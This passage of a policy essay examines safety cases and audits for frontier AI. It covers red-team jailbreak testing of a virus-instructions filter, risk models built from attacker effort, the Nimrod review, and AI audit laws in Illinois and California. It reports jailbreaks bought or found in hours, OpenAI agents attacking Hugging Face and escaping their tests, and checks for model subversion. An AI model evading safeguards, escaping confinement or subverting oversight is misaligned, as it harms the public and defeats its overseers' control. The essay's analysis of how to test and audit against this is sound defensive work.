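| Claim | A person without scientific training cannot get usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus from the chatbot. |
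| Evidence | Five experienced jailbreakers tried for 20 days each and got no such instructions. |
| Argument | They are more skilled than an untrained person and tried harder than one would, so an untrained person would fail too. |
| Doubt about the claim | Someone outside the test has already obtained the instructions. |
| Doubt about the evidence | The software that scored the answers overlooked some successes. |
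| Doubt about the argument | An untrained person could buy a jailbreak from someone more skilled than the testers. |

The doubt about the argument is the easiest to miss. A report that lists only the testers' results may be entirely accurate and yet not prompt a reader to consider people who buy jailbreaks. Critics can challenge the argument only if the provider has written it down.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

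Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a full control case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a class of risks above a chosen threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to the harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
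- As long as the safeguards and certain procedures stay in place, help along that route keeps the risk below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The evidence for the middle claim comes mainly from a red team. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and each tester tries to get them answered. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). This produces a curve for each tester that relates hours spent evading the safeguards to requests fulfilled.

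Suspending accounts is also a safeguard, but banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and this determines the penalty.

The developer then puts these times into a model of the risk per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

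Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The safeguards change only p. Suppose a novice would make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, and the red team's results imply that getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days. Then

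p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some novices give up before then.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes two a day, so the project takes 50 days with an unprotected model. The project has a 5% chance of success if the novice finishes it and none otherwise. There are ten attempts a year, 30% of novices are willing to work for 50 days, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 0.30 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $150 million a year. Based on the red team's results, the safeguards add 40 days. Only 10% of novices would work for 90 days, so the expected damage falls to $50 million a year. If novices would cause $20 million of damage a year without any AI, the protected model adds $30 million, which is below a threshold of $40 million.

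Suppose a better red team had attacked the same filter and its results had added only ten days. If 25% of novices would work for 60 days, the expected damage is $125 million, of which the assistant adds $105 million. The developer should then no longer release the model, even though the filter is unchanged.

### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

A weak red team therefore makes the risk look smaller, and Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this. In their safety case, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success and gives them at least the information and resources a novice would have. It also makes sure they have no competing incentive, such as shares in the company. The robustness claim is thus tested by attack, and the safety case states how much its conclusion depends on that test. The Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice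 must also justify accepting a risk, but the Code does not require developers to calculate the amount of risk from the attackers' effort.

Other parts of the case have no comparable test and rely on experts to judge whether the requests represent the route to harm, how many people would make an attempt, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do. If 20% of novices, rather than 10%, were willing to work for 90 days, the expected damage in the example would be $100 million. The assistant would then add $80 million, twice the threshold, even if the red team had performed well.

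Experts also judge that the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold by helping anyone other than novices, so the calculation excludes, for example, a trained biologist with a laboratory. If that judgement is wrong, the red team's results do not help, because the developer chose the requests and testers with novices in mind.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false and that its parameters are highly uncertain. They respond by making every assumption conservative, so that the errors exaggerate the risk. But they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Using one is reasonable as long as the reader sees how the answer changes with the inputs, because a single figure of $30 million would hide most of the uncertainty.

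The method could be demanding. Experts at the British AI Security Institute needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. If a novice could find or buy one with the same effort, that would add about a day to the 50-day project, and the safeguards would hardly reduce the risk. The developer could object that novices are much slower than government experts, but it would then have to measure how much slower they are and how easily they could get a jailbreak from somebody else.

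A jailbreak can also appear after release, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working, offers a bounty, and commits to reducing the risk within a month if the estimate approaches the threshold. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices need a long time to complete a project, so a response within a month would have been fast enough. Clymer and colleagues have no solution for harms that someone could cause within days, which may include some cyberattacks.

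### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, published by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. This combination of fuel and heat had been part of the design for decades.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The ministry's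 project team then rated the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

This is a strong warning for AI regulation because the Nimrod's safety case had the list of hazards, the rating for each and the independent adviser that a regulator would look for. A provider whose earlier models have caused no known disaster could easily make the same assumption and treat its safety case as a formality. The review does not show how often safety cases fail in this way, since nobody investigates the ones that prevent accidents. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, not abolished, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

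### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers the problem more basic than careless work. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification, she argued that, because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods of regulation.

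The bias can affect even a safety case that includes a serious attack. After a contest like the one Nasr and colleagues organised, an engineer could cite the low success rate per submission and leave out that the attackers eventually won.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers who believe in their product are biased whether or not they write one. Without a safety case, the engineers still have reasons for thinking the product safe, but nobody else can examine those reasons. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a revised method, Assurance 2.0, which has the writers search actively for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and record how they resolved each one. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University go further and base confidence in a claim on how many of the doubts about it the writers have eliminated.

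These replies answer much of Leveson's objection, but a list of doubts is only as good as the search for them. Writers who want to finish may list only the doubts they can already answer, so somebody else should look for the rest and have a reason to find them, as the red team does for the virus filter. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, nobody has a similar reason to attack the experts' estimate of how long novices persist, although the conclusion depends on that estimate just as much.

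### OpenAI's safety cases for training

After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI applied the idea to an earlier stage, training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable.

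The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not extend to a model's use inside the company or by customers, so they would not require a safety case for the virus filter. OpenAI's guidelines do recommend using versions of the model saved during training to attack the closed environment in which it runs and every service it could reach. This is a sensible choice of attacker, since the environment has to contain the model itself.

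Several of the proposals address confirmation bias. According to 卜's report on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff would look for flaws in the safety case, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent that the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovered a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, the company would activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

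To keep a safety case from becoming a formality, as the Nimrod aircraft's did, a dissenter needs time, access and some protection from colleagues who want to start training. The proposal would help by making senior leaders answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto would still work for OpenAI, and a delay would cost the company money. Rewarding the dissenter for finding serious flaws would make the role more like an attacker's.

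OpenAI already does at least part of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from their closed environments. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators that OpenAI admitted that month, will examine four claims that could support a safety case: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that its reasoning would be detectable. Each claim is specific enough for an outsider to refute.

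### What the new audit laws require

American states have chosen audits. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, they must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. They must also follow this framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

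The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. None of this requires the auditor to attack a safeguard. The framework must describe the developer's approach to having third parties assess how effective its safeguards are, but the Act does not specify how often these assessments should happen or what the assessors should try. Like the certification of a car maker's CSMS, the audit concerns the company's processes.

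What the auditor can find therefore depends on how the developer words its framework. The examples below are invented.

| Wording of the framework | What would count as a deviation |
|---|---|
| "We may engage outside testers where appropriate." | Almost nothing |
| "Five outside jailbreakers will attack the filter for 20 business days before each release." | A release after 15 days of testing |
| "We will not release the model if they find a universal jailbreak." | A release after they found one |

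Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve published frameworks they examined used wording like that in the first row, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. The Illinois Act allows a developer to weaken its commitments but requires it to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company that struggles to meet a strict commitment could therefore avoid a bad audit next year by publicly relaxing the commitment now.

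The same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so an audit of compliance should cover those statements. If a developer advertises that its filter stops nearly all attempts to get help with viruses, the auditor would have good reason to ask who tried to defeat it. The developer can defend a mistaken statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but a claim of robustness is hard to call reasonable if nobody has seriously tested it, and an auditor could point this out.

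An auditor who wanted to attack the filter might still lack the access or experience to do so. The Act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit and does not mention access to the model. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but need not have broken a safeguard.

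The rules on independence and publication are stricter. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, while the results of a CSMS audit normally stay with the authorities. The state attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

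TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the House, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. They probably could if auditors only have to compare a company's conduct with its own framework. TechNet's objection would be stronger against a law that made auditors decide whether a safeguard is robust enough, because there is no agreed standard for how robust a safeguard must be.

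California's SB 813 could allow more technical work. It became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and takes effect in January. A press release from the California State Senate describes a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems and models. An assessment can include an attack on a model's safeguards, but a developer that expects to do badly does not have to take part. A committee paper from the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill with two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements and a more advanced one based on emerging best practice. If the agency in charge adopted something similar and made a determined attack part of the advanced standard, developers could compete for a certificate that was hard to get.

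California's AB 1405, a separate bill that the Assembly passed in 2025, would require auditors to register with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. The register could exclude dishonest auditors, but the bill leaves the content of an audit to other laws.

Accounts of the audit duty in New York's RAISE Act differ. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the act requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. The New York governor's summary at the signing in December 2025 mentioned published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours and a new oversight office, but no audit. Even if the duty exists, one audit at the start could not cover the models and filters that the developer releases later.

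### What a process audit can find

Attacking a model does not reveal some dangerous failures. Months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests in 2026, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI has since said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

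A team attacking the virus filter at that time could have worked for months without learning of the emails. An auditor who asked for every safety concern raised in the past year and the company's answer to each might have found them in a day. The Illinois audit is well suited to finding such concerns because the auditor must assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. A yearly audit could still come too late to prevent an escape.

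Such an auditor would find obvious gaps at many companies. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. They suggest that AI companies can copy good practice in these areas from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier models are still developing. An auditor can therefore judge a company's chain of command with more confidence than the filters on its models.

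Process audits are also cheaper. In Italy, a CSMS audit takes at most 48 person-days (three people for 16 days). The minimum attack on a European bank takes 180 person-days (three testers for 12 weeks), not counting work by the intelligence company, the bank's staff or the authority. The sectors differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a regulator could pay for several audits with the money for one serious attack. A single audit can also cover procedures that apply to all of a company's models.

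The saving is false if the regulator mistakes the audit for a test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of verifying compliance into controls, which concern a company's processes, and tests, which measure how a system behaves, and treats the two as complementary. Its list covers high-risk systems, a different category from general-purpose models, and classes red teaming as a test. But the assessor's task under that heading is to examine whether adversarial testing "is conducted", which an assessor can do by checking that a test report exists.

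Without attacking anything themselves, auditors could also check that the testers in that report attacked the same filter that customers use, that the log includes the successful attempts, and that nobody stopped the work when it began to threaten the release date. These checks would make the record of a serious attack much more trustworthy. But if the provider's own staff had only tried ten old jailbreaks for an afternoon, the same audit would confirm an accurate record of a weak test.
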